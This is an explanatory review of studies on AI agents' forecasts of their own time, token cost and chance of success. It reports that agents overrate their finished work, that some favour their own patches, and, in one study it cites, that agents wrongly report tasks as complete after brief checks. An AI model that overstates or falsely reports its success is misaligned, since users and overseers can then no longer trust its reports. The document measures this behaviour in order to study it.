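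Alternatively, the two figures may be different kinds of average. An ordinary average of ratios is higher than their geometric mean, and the gap grows with the scatter. If the ratios in the main experiment are log-normally distributed, their ordinary average would be about 6 for Sol and 2.6 for Fable 5.1, close to the early figures of 7 and 3. If this explains the difference, Sol's forecasts may not have improved much between the two experiments, and the factor of 3 is the better guide for correcting them.

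### The opposite of the planning fallacy?

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko contrast their agents, which overestimated with bias factors between 1.3 and 3, with people, who tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. In the same terms, the students who forecast when they would submit their theses had a ratio of mean forecast to mean actual time of about 0.6, and a software project that overruns by 30–40% has a ratio between 0.7 and 0.8.

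These numbers are less comparable than they look, because half of the AgentTime runs took less than about 15 minutes, whereas people's underestimates come mostly from projects that took days or months.

The cause is probably different too. People who commit the planning fallacy ignore what they know about earlier tasks, but an agent in a fresh session usually has no record of its earlier runs. Both tend to forecast from a list of planned steps. People underestimate the total when they leave out delays, while an agent can overestimate it by assuming each step takes as long as it would take a person.

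Programmers also report overestimates, and much larger ones. The blog post *coding agents sense of time* collects several. In one, Claude estimated three to four weeks for a chatbot feature that took a day. In another, a phase of work estimated at 6 to 8 hours took about 10 minutes, so the estimate was 36 to 48 times too long. People write about these cases because the errors are striking, so the cases are a poor guide to the typical error. Many of the estimates also appeared in project plans, where nobody had asked the agent how long it would need, so they may well be estimates for a human professional.

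No other group seems to have published a repeat of the AgentTime forecasting experiment yet. The closest later study, *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), tests whether agents check the date when a user returns to a conversation after a break. The agents usually checked when they needed to, calling a clock tool in 158 of 210 responses when the user's message did not give the date and in 30 of 210 when it did. However, they cannot learn from a clock how long a task they haven't started will take.

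## Forecasts of tokens and cost, before and during a run

Agents usually overestimate how many minutes a task will take but underestimate how many tokens it will use. The user pays for those tokens, and because an agent reads most of its text many times, modestly misjudging the work can throw the cost estimate off by a lot.

### Paying for the same text again

A language model does not remember the earlier steps of a task. At every step, the harness sends it the session so far, including the instructions, the files it has opened, the results of its commands and its own messages. If the session starts with L tokens and each step adds another g, a run of n steps has a total input of

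n · L + g · n(n − 1)/2.

The second part grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Providers reduce the effect by storing text they have already processed and charging much less to reread it. For Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lists prices per million tokens of $6.25 for new input, $0.50 for reread input and $25 for output. The table applies these prices to two possible runs of the date filter. Both start with 10,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the session, including 500 that the model writes.

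| | 40 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Total input tokens | 1.96 million | 7.12 million |
| Cost of output | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Cost of new input | $0.55 | $1.05 |
| Cost of re-reading | $0.94 | $3.48 |
| Total cost | $1.99 | $5.53 |

Doubling the number of steps doubles the output tokens, but multiplies the input tokens by 3.6 and the cost by 2.8. An agent that predicts half as many steps as it takes will therefore underestimate the cost by a larger factor than the number of steps.

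In real sessions, the imbalance between tokens read and written is even greater. Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex for their own work. The models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, a ratio of almost 300 to 1. At the median step, a model re-read about 119,000 tokens and wrote 214. Re-reading made up 59.5% of the estimated cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%.

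The discount also depends on how soon the user replies, which an agent can't foresee. Providers delete the stored text after a while, so a long pause means paying the full price again. At the end of the 80-step run, the session contains about 170,000 tokens. Re-reading them costs about $0.08 if the user replies at once, but about $1.05 if the stored text has been deleted.

Output can still be the largest part of the bill. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five software tasks and found that output was only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Smékal notes that this share depends on the provider's prices and on how much of the input gets the discount. To forecast cost, an agent therefore needs to know the prices and predict how many tokens of each kind it will use, not only the total.

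### How much the cost of a task varies

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of agents' token forecasts. In it, eight models attempted each of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified four times, all using the same harness, OpenHands. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder.

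On average, a model's most expensive run of a task used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. The more expensive runs weren't clearly better. Success rose slightly from the cheapest run of a task to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the models more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

Smékal's runs provide an independent check on the factor of two. Kimi K3 did each task 15 times with the same description and settings. For a typical task, the costs had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, meaning that about two thirds of the runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount. If costs are log-normally distributed, the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to what Bai and colleagues found.

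The same figure implies that a forecaster who knew each task's typical cost exactly would still have a typical miss factor of about 1.26, because of chance. That error is modest, so chance alone doesn't explain very poor forecasts. This minimum error may be larger for harder work, since Kimi K3 nearly always solved four of the five tasks, and Bai and colleagues found more variation between runs on expensive tasks.

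Users control some of the variation through their choice of settings, task description and model. When Smékal raised Kimi K3's reasoning effort from low to maximum, the typical cost of a run rose from 12 cents to 56 cents. Cutting a full task description down to a short user story raised the cost by about 30%, and on one task by 115%. Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5 did on the same tasks. An agent's forecast of its own cost therefore needs to account for which model it runs on and how the user has set it up.

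Human estimates of difficulty are only a weak guide to token use. Bai and colleagues compared token use with annotators' ratings of how long each issue would take a developer, merging the two longest groups to leave three levels. Kendall's tau, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for rankings that agree on every pair, was 0.32. This somewhat understates how good the ratings are, because tau can't reach 1 when one ranking has only three levels. Only 6.7% of the issues rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average issue rated over an hour. The ratings can therefore separate very small jobs from large ones, but most issues in between overlap heavily in token use.

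### Agents' forecasts before they start

Bai and colleagues then asked each agent to forecast its own token use on the same 500 issues. The agent could look through the code and run the existing tests, but was told not to fix anything. It had to divide the work into stages, such as reading, debugging and checking, and estimate the input and output tokens for each. The prompt included a human-written worked example in which an agent inspected a project and forecast 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens. Each model made three forecasts per issue.

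The forecasts predicted actual token use only weakly. The highest correlation between forecast and actual tokens was 0.39 for output (Sonnet 4.5) and 0.38 for input (Kimi K2). With a correlation of 0.39, a straight line fitted to the forecasts would explain about 15% of the variance in token use. Every model except Kimi K2 forecast its output tokens better than its input tokens.

All eight models also tended to forecast too few tokens, especially for input. Their input forecasts stayed within a narrow range even when actual input ran into the millions. The squared growth of input would explain part of this. In the date filter example, an agent that expected 40 steps instead of 80 would underestimate its output by a factor of 2 and its input by a factor of 3.6. Planning by stages may also contribute, since an agent, like a person, can easily leave out the failed attempts between stages.

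The example in the prompt could have anchored the forecasts, so Bai and colleagues repeated the test without it. Most models no longer followed the instruction to forecast instead of fixing the issue. The two that did, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, underestimated even more, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The example therefore didn't cause the underestimates. It may have pulled forecasts up towards its large numbers, but anchoring alone would not explain why the agents were better at telling expensive tasks from cheap ones when they had the example.

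Forecasting can be expensive because the agent has to read the code first. A forecast cost less than 6% of the cost of the task for GPT-5.2, 32% for Sonnet 4.5, and more than 200% for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Spending more did not reliably make the forecast better, as Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 both did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

A cheap trial run can be more informative than a forecast. Smékal used four of the five tasks to learn how cost changes with the description and the reasoning effort, and then predicted the cost of the fifth under each combination. The median error was 161% without any run of the fifth task, and 36% after one run at low effort, which cost 11 cents. A trial run is useful to someone who will run the same task many times or wants to know what more effort would cost. Someone who needs the task done only once would already have the result after the trial run.

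Bai and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's 90% ranges for its total tokens contained only 52.7% of the outcomes, which suggests that the problem has not gone away.

### Forecasts during a run

A forecast made at the start can't take account of what the agent discovers along the way. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether models can forecast the rest of a run once it is under way. The name stands for "budget-aware agent", and the test has four steps:

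1. An agent does a task without being asked for any forecast, while the researchers record every step, its cost and the outcome.
2. They replay the record to the same model up to the end of the first step, then up to the end of the second, and so on, leaving out the last. Each time, they add a summary of what the run has used so far and the limit it must stay within.
3. The model gives a range for how much more the run will need, or declares that it can no longer succeed within the limit.
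4. The researchers compare each answer with what the recorded run went on to use and whether it succeeded.

The forecasts come from a replay, so they cannot change the work, and the tokens used for forecasting do not count towards the cost of the task.

Lin and colleagues tested five models in four environments: Sokoban, Search-R1, SWE-bench and Warehouse. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and in Search-R1 a model answers questions by searching for documents. Warehouse simulates a company that has to reach a cash target within limits on time, storage space and spending, so the model forecasts those resources instead of tokens.

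The score for a range from A to B, when the run actually needed another R, is

1 − (B − A)/R,

as long as the range contains R and the result isn't negative. Otherwise the score is 0. It is also 0 if the model wrongly declares a successful run impossible. If a run needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,100 scores 0.7. A range of 500 to 1,500 scores 0 despite containing the right answer, because it is as wide as the answer itself.

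This score favours narrow ranges so strongly that a model can score worse by reporting its uncertainty accurately. Suppose a model knows only that the run will need between 500 and 1,500 more tokens, with every number equally likely. A range of 500 to 1,500 would score 0.09 on average. A range of 1,000 to 1,500 would average 0.30, even though it would be wrong half the time. Coverage, which Lin and colleagues call the hit rate, is therefore easier to interpret. They calculated it for runs that succeeded.

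| Hit rate | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 Instant | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 30.3% | 22.3% | 23.2% | 44.3% | 6.5% |
| Search-R1 | 23.1% | 36.5% | 20.7% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| Sokoban | 46.4% | 45.1% | 8.8% | 36.0% | 10.8% |
| Warehouse | 35.9% | 17.3% | 50.2% | 24.7% | 17.3% |

Only one of the 20 hit rates is above 50%. The models had to give ranges that were as tight as possible but still contained the true figure. The prompts didn't specify a confidence level, so we can't say exactly how high the rates should have been. The models also used little or no reasoning, and might have done better with more. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, their forecasts were too low more often than too high.

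Models that were better at a task were not much better at forecasting it. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success and forecasting, but they describe the forecasting measure in one place as the hit rate and in another as judging whether a run can succeed. The success rates and hit rates they list have a correlation of about 0.44 across three environments, excluding Warehouse, which has no success rate. Without Qwen3, which was poor at both, the correlation is close to zero. A user choosing among the four stronger models therefore can't identify the best forecaster by picking the one that solves the most tasks.

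Seeing more of the run did not reliably help either. Lin and colleagues had models predict whether a run would succeed, and compared their scores after the first step with their scores over all steps. On a measure combining successful and failing runs, Gemini's predictions on Sokoban scored 21.9 points higher over all steps, while Qwen3's on SWE-bench scored 12.5 points lower.

In Warehouse, they also compared the models with simple extrapolation, which assumes the rest of the run will use resources at the same rate as before. The models were mostly better at forecasting storage space, particularly early in the run, but extrapolation often forecast spending as well as they did. Extrapolation has an advantage here that it would lack in most software tasks, because every Warehouse run has a fixed length.

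### Stopping runs that are going to fail

Failed runs can use a large share of the tokens. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had a small open model repair short programs. Of 544 runs without a tight limit, 144 failed and 136 reached a safety limit of 40,000 tokens. With a much lower limit, the cost per solved task fell to about a twelfth, but the share of tasks solved fell by 20 percentage points. Telling the model about the limit did not help.

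A fixed limit stops promising runs along with hopeless ones. An agent that predicted failure early could stop only the hopeless ones, but the models in BAGEN predicted it late. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time with 60% of the budget used. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget.

Lin and colleagues calculated that acting on even these late warnings, by stopping each run the first time the model declared it impossible, would have saved between 28% (Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens in failed runs. The overall success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would otherwise have succeeded.

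The savings varied widely between environments. In Search-R1, where most models finish in two to four steps, three of the five models never stopped a failing run. In Warehouse, the models saved 42% to 91%, but some also stopped many good runs. GPT-5.2 wrongly declared success impossible 176 times there. Each run had about ten forecasts, so these errors must have affected at least 18 of the 64 runs that could have succeeded.

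SWE-bench is closest to the programmer's situation, and its results are more encouraging. The models would have saved 7% to 51% of the tokens in failed runs without stopping any successful run in the sample. The sample was small, with 5 to 12 stopped runs per model. The savings also leave out the cost of asking the agent whether it should continue, which is higher if it has to re-read the session at every step. Asking only every ten steps would cost much less. Lin and colleagues also trained smaller models to make these forecasts, with mixed success.

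### Too few tokens and too many minutes

Agents underestimate their tokens, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that they mostly overestimate their minutes. A duration forecast depends on how fast the agent thinks it works as well as how much it expects to write. The table shows how both errors can occur in the same run of the date filter.

| | Actual run | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 80 | 40 |
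| Input tokens | 7.12 million | 1.96 million |
| Output tokens | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Output tokens per second | 80 | 20 |
| Minutes spent writing | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Other minutes | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Total minutes | 15.0 | 23.4 |

The agent expects to produce half as much output as it actually does, at a quarter of its actual speed, so it expects writing to take twice as long as it does. Its forecast of total time is too high by a factor of about 1.6, while its forecast of input tokens is too low by a factor of 3.6. The agent must also be underestimating its speed, because expecting too few steps would, by itself, make the forecasts of both tokens and time too low.

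An agent can forecast a run's duration without estimating its speed in tokens. For example, an agent that plans 40 steps and allows 45 seconds for each, perhaps because a person would need that long, will forecast 30 minutes. If the run takes 80 steps of about 11 seconds each, it lasts about 15 minutes. The forecast is then twice the actual duration, even though the agent predicted only half the steps.

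An agent may also leave the cost of re-reading out of its forecast. In the 80-step run, counting each input token only once gives about 170,000 tokens instead of 7.12 million. Re-reading stored text adds relatively little time, so this mistake could make a token forecast far too low while barely affecting a duration forecast. But it can't fully explain the underestimates, because Lin and colleagues did not count re-read text for SWE-bench, and the models' forecasts were still too low. Bai and colleagues also found underestimates for output, which the agent writes only once.

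*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* argues that a model has no access to its own generation speed, so an agent could plausibly assume the wrong speed in its forecast. The effect would depend on the work. In the developers' sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, tools took about 60% of the time between a request and its answer. For such work, an agent that judged everything else correctly would double its forecast if it assumed a speed about 3.5 times too low. On tasks that consist mostly of thinking and writing, a smaller error would double the forecast.

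No study has yet asked the same agents to forecast both minutes and tokens for the same runs, so none of these explanations is established. GPT-5 made both errors, but it overestimated the time for short tasks, most of which needed only one response, and underestimated the tokens for long software tasks. The studies also differ in their other models, their prompts and the amount of reasoning. A researcher could test the explanations by asking an agent to forecast its steps, output tokens and minutes before each task, then comparing all three forecasts with the actual run.

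## Forecasts of whether the agent will succeed

A forecast of 15 minutes is of little use if the work will probably fail. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 gave its own finished work a 61% chance of success on average, but 27% of it passed. Suppose each attempt at the date filter takes 15 minutes, and the programmer notices every failure and restarts the agent. Getting a working filter would take about 25 minutes on average if the agent succeeds 61% of the time, and about 56 minutes if it succeeds 27% of the time.

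Researchers first asked models about single questions, and in 2022 Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models can partly predict which ones they will answer correctly. Recent models judge such answers quite well. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% of the questions right, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 5 for a human tester. The errors are usually much larger on agents' tasks. Forecasts of success are nearly always too high, although most separate successes from failures somewhat better than chance.

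### Forecasts before an attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for their probability of success on each of 1,140 single-response Python tasks, and separately had them do the tasks. The researchers switched off reasoning because a model that reasons first could solve the task before giving its forecast.

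Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Even so, most Claude models were worse at predicting which tasks they would complete than several of the Llama and GPT models.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked the same question about tasks that an agent does on a command line, such as configuring a server. The three models received only the task description. One of them, GLM-5.2, is a large open model, and the other two are small enough to run on a personal computer.

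| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite: success rate | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| TBLite: forecast too high by | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: forecast too high by | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

Combining the rows gives average forecasts of about 86%, 77% and 80% on TBLite, and 77%, 56% and 63% on the harder Terminal-Bench. The models' forecasts fell by nearly as much as their success rates between the two benchmarks, but were much less accurate about how often each model would succeed. On one task, GLM and Qwen both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

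GLM's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 on TBLite, better than the small models' 0.30 to 0.40. However, GLM would have scored slightly better by forecasting a 73% chance of success every time.

### Forecasts after seeing past failures

Barkan and colleagues then offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The model could accept or decline each one. They chose the contracts so that the model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, so the model could see how often it had failed. They ran 512 of these sequences.

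On the ninth contract, every model still forecast an average success rate above 50%. This could be reasonable, since a model that starts with a forecast of 80% and gives it as much weight as ten past tasks should forecast 67% after four successes in eight. But GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts. It kept accepting too many contracts and roughly broke even.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profits rose. Its ability to tell which contracts it could do, as measured by AUROC, did not improve, but it had started to use that ability to choose among offers. Suppose an agent can do 50 of 100 contracts. If it accepts them all, it earns nothing. If it accepts only the 50 that look most promising, and succeeds at 32 and fails at the other 18, it earns $14. An agent whose forecasts contained no information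 would earn nothing on average, however few contracts it accepted.

The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Past failures can therefore make an agent more cautious, but the agent mostly doesn't learn from them which tasks it will fail.

### Before, during and after the same run

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts made at different points in the same runs. Three agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software issues that usually require changes to several files. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not run code.

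Before the run, this second agent saw the task and the project. After the run, it also saw the finished patch (the changes to the code). In a further test, the researchers told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean forecast before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
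| Mean estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All nine average forecasts were far too high. The Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Gemini's forecasts before the run were almost always close to 100%, so they could hardly distinguish one task from another.

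For all three models, forecasts made before the run had a higher AUROC than those made after it, although the later forecasts used more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the run, the forecasting agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the coding agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in another program. The forecasting agent raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a reasonable-looking patch, but the patch failed.

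The early forecasts' advantage may well be due to chance, since none of the three differences is statistically significant. If both kinds of forecast were equally good, the early ones would still do better for all three models at least one time in eight, and probably more often because the models attempted the same tasks. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch didn't help much.

Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates when the agents had completed a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps. Confidence fell steadily, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini, and from 58% to 17% for Claude. It fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and for Claude slightly more in successful runs, so the drop did not help predict failure.

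Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite trend in Claude Sonnet models, which became more overconfident as they worked. The study asked ten models to forecast their success after every tool call on 499 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly became confident about tasks they went on to solve. It later fell below its starting value as they slowly became confident about tasks they failed. Models that reasoned at length made no better forecasts than the others.

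The two results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the model that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to judge a partial record. An agent that sees three quarters of a job may give a low estimate simply because the job is unfinished. That would explain why Claude's average estimate fell to 17% and then rose to 61% once the patch was complete.

A later study, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found much better discrimination after a run. It asked four models how confident they were in the patches they had just written for SWE-bench Verified. The AUROCs were 0.70 to 0.83, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 in the earlier study. The reason for the difference is unclear because the tasks and most of the models also differed. The models in the later study also seem to have written each patch in a single call, without testing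 and revising it, which may have left more easily spotted failures.

### Asking the agent to look for bugs

In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, telling the agent to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points compared with an ordinary review. Among patches that failed, the share given at least a 70% chance of success dropped from 72% to 45%. A bug-finding review cost $0.52 on average, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary one.

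One failed patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, was meant to include a new identifier in search results. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer found that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

But a prompt can also reduce overconfidence by making an agent more pessimistic about every patch. If every estimate falls by 12 points, the estimates are no better at distinguishing patches that work from patches that fail, and the user could have subtracted the 12 points without running another review. This is roughly what happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points for patches that passed and 12 for patches that failed.

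The prompt seems to have helped the other two models more. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for patches that passed and 18 for those that failed, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. These gaps between passing and failing patches could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09). Even after the models were asked to look for bugs, the average estimate was 20 to 40 points too high.

Kaddour and colleagues also used 25 patches to check whether agents favour their own work. Both models rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT solved more tasks in the main experiment, so its preference for its own patches may partly reflect their quality. Both models also overrated each other's patches.

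### Self-scores on ProgramBench

On ProgramBench, the score is the share of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to score their own finished work from 0 to 100.

In the first study, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their programs by about 20% on average, and their self-scores were only weakly related to the true scores. In the second, GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, and gave scores in the mid-90s to some programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10%. It gave 86 to two programs whose true scores were 99.5 and 96.7.

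The two models may have given themselves similar scores, which were too high for Opus 4.8's programs and too low for Opus 5's. Opus 4.8's programs passed 65% of the tests on average, so overrating them by 20% means an average self-score of about 80 to 85. Opus 5's programs passed 96.8%, which left little room to overrate them. Its underrating therefore doesn't show that it is modest or that it knows its own work better.

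The two studies also worded the question differently. In the first, the agent had to give a score from its "own sense of effort", which could mean how hard it had tried. In the second, the agent was asked how well it had done in a separate message after the work, and that question may suggest that something is wrong. Both models in the second study judged that their work on one program, the source code of the PHP language, had gone badly, but they still gave themselves about 70 when the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

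### Results for the newest models

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved mathematics problems in geometric analysis. The model chose 100 conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a probability for each. Khaitan and colleagues removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it solved nine of the 87, or 10%.

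The model solved nine open problems, which is impressive, but its forecasts were about six times too high. Some of that error comes from letting the model choose the conjectures. If its judgments contain random errors, it will tend to pick conjectures it has overrated. The forecasts were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, though with only nine successes the true value could easily be 0.1 or 0.2 higher or lower.

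*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy on research questions that an agent answers by searching for evidence. When GPT-5.6 Sol put its confidence at 90% or more, its confidence averaged 98.5% and it was right 83% of the time.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, accept or reject finished code. Half of the code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

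This test was hard because all the wrong code came from runs in which an agent had already submitted it as finished, so few of the mistakes that agents notice for themselves remained. Still, the result suggests that a user can't fix the problem just by choosing a more sceptical model.

### Are the benchmarks just too hard?

Researchers often choose benchmarks with high failure rates, and this alone could make a sensible forecaster look overconfident. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of the tasks people normally give it, and can't tell from a description that a task is unusually hard. It will also forecast 70% on SWE-bench Pro, which is about 40 points too high.

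Difficulty probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it. On the contracts, models had an even chance of success and still forecast too high. GLM-5.2 solved 73% of one set of tasks, and its forecasts were still 13 points too high. When Suvarna and colleagues moved each model to the harder benchmark, its success rate fell by 10 to 24 points, but its overconfidence rose by only 2 or 3 points. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) also found that agents wrongly reported a task as complete more often on easier tasks, after looking around only briefly.

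Models aren't always overconfident on very hard tasks. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), models wrote proofs in theoretical computer science and stated their confidence with each one. A separate checker accepted only about 2% of Claude Opus 4.8's proofs. The model's typical calibration error was about 2 points, so it must have given most of its proofs very low confidence. It could have done this without being able to tell which proofs were correct.

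### Hidden tests and unclear questions

An agent may also correctly judge that its patch works but wrongly predict that it will pass. Hidden tests can reject a working patch because, for example, it gives a function a different name from the one the tests use. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep extending the same software, such mismatches caused about 11% of the failures. Not all of these failures are unfair, since an agent may have ignored a name it was given.

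Unfair tests would have to be much more common to explain the results on SWE-bench Pro. After a run, Claude Opus 4.5 put its chance of success at 61% on average, but only 27 of its 100 patches passed. For that average to be right, the tests would have to have wrongly rejected 34 of its 73 failed patches, or nearly half. For Gemini, they would have to have wrongly rejected 55 of 78. To make the grading fair, Cuadron and Gupta also checked that the original developers' code passed every hidden test, and had three families of models compare each task description with its tests. Even with these checks, their reviewers did barely better than chance.

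Agents may also be answering a different question from the one the researcher meant. "Can you solve this?" could mean "will your next attempt succeed?" or "is this within your ability?" On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B's average forecast was about 80%. It succeeded in 42% of single attempts, but solved 85% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. Tmax-9B forecast about 77% and solved 84% at least once. Both averages would therefore be about right, or slightly low, as forecasts of solving a task at least once. The match may be a coincidence, and it does not hold for some individual tasks, such as the one Qwen never solved despite forecasting an 88% chance of success. Researchers could test this explanation by stating in the prompt that the agent gets one attempt.

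Unclear wording can't explain the contract results, where the model had one attempt and lost money if it failed. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions were consistent with their stated probabilities, allowing for some risk aversion, so the models were acting on their high estimates. This is the best evidence that at least some of the overconfidence is real, though it comes from 2024 and 2025 models working without reasoning.

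### When failure is easy to see

Agents judge their success best when failure leaves obvious signs. Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of task and found that the AUROC of confidence stated after a run was 0.85 to 0.94 in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. It was 0.58 to 0.83 in AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps and a failed run can look normal.

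The signs that coding agents rely on can mislead them. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that ran business software and almost always reported success. The software flagged errors in the agent's code immediately, but the agent got no sign that a business decision was bad until the final grading. An agent's own tests also help less than one would expect. In *FeatureArc*'s comparison of runs of the same work, 53% of runs in which the agent's own final tests passed also passed the hidden tests, compared with 48% of runs in which the agent's own tests failed.

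Better training may help agents recognize less obvious signs of failure. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent on the outcomes of its own runs, which raised its AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Even without such training, the agent that adds the date filter will probably notice if it breaks the search page. But if the filter leaves out the last day of the range, and neither the existing tests nor the agent's own tests check for that, the agent may well report a 90% chance that everything works.

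## Knowing how much time has passed and working for a set time

Agents judge how long a task took best when the session contains clock readings, just as they judge their success best when failure leaves visible signs. An agent can learn to forecast from a finished task only if it knows how long the task took. If it spends 15 minutes on the date filter but remembers spending an hour, it will forecast about an hour for the next filter. An agent that can control how long it works can also make its own forecast come true.

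### Estimating how long a finished task took

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how many minutes each of its finished runs had taken, twice in each of five conditions. The runs covered 23 AgentTime tasks, none of which had a requested duration. Ten tasks involved reproducing published research results, ten were GPQA Diamond science questions, and three were command-line jobs.

| Condition | What the agent could use |
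|---|---|
| Oracle | A copy of the finished session, its usual tools and a tool that gives the elapsed time |
| Native | A copy of the session and its usual tools |
| Context-only | A copy of the session, with all tools switched off |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the session log, including the model's reasoning, and no tools |
| Scrubbed | The transcript without timestamps, other time cues or the model's reasoning |

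With the elapsed-time tool, the estimates were almost exact. Errors changed little across the next three conditions, even as the agents lost all their tools. In the scrubbed condition, Sol's typical miss factor rose from 1.07 to 5.38, Astra's from roughly 1.04 to about 2.6, and Fable's from roughly 1.4 to about 2.6.

Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from the science questions. Without them, Astra typically missed by a factor of 1.4 in the scrubbed condition, Sol by 1.7 and Fable by 2.0. Sol's typical miss over all 23 tasks was a factor of 5.38, which implies a factor of about 24 on the ten science questions. The same calculation gives about 6 for Astra and 4 for Fable.

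The missing reasoning may explain much of this. Answering a science question consists almost entirely of reasoning, so without it the transcript contains little more than a question and an answer, which don't show whether the agent thought for ten seconds or ten minutes. A transcript of research code still shows the commands the agent ran. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of losing time cues from the effect of losing the reasoning. Asking for minutes may also have increased the error on short runs, since an agent that answers "1 minute" for a 20-second run is wrong by a factor of three.

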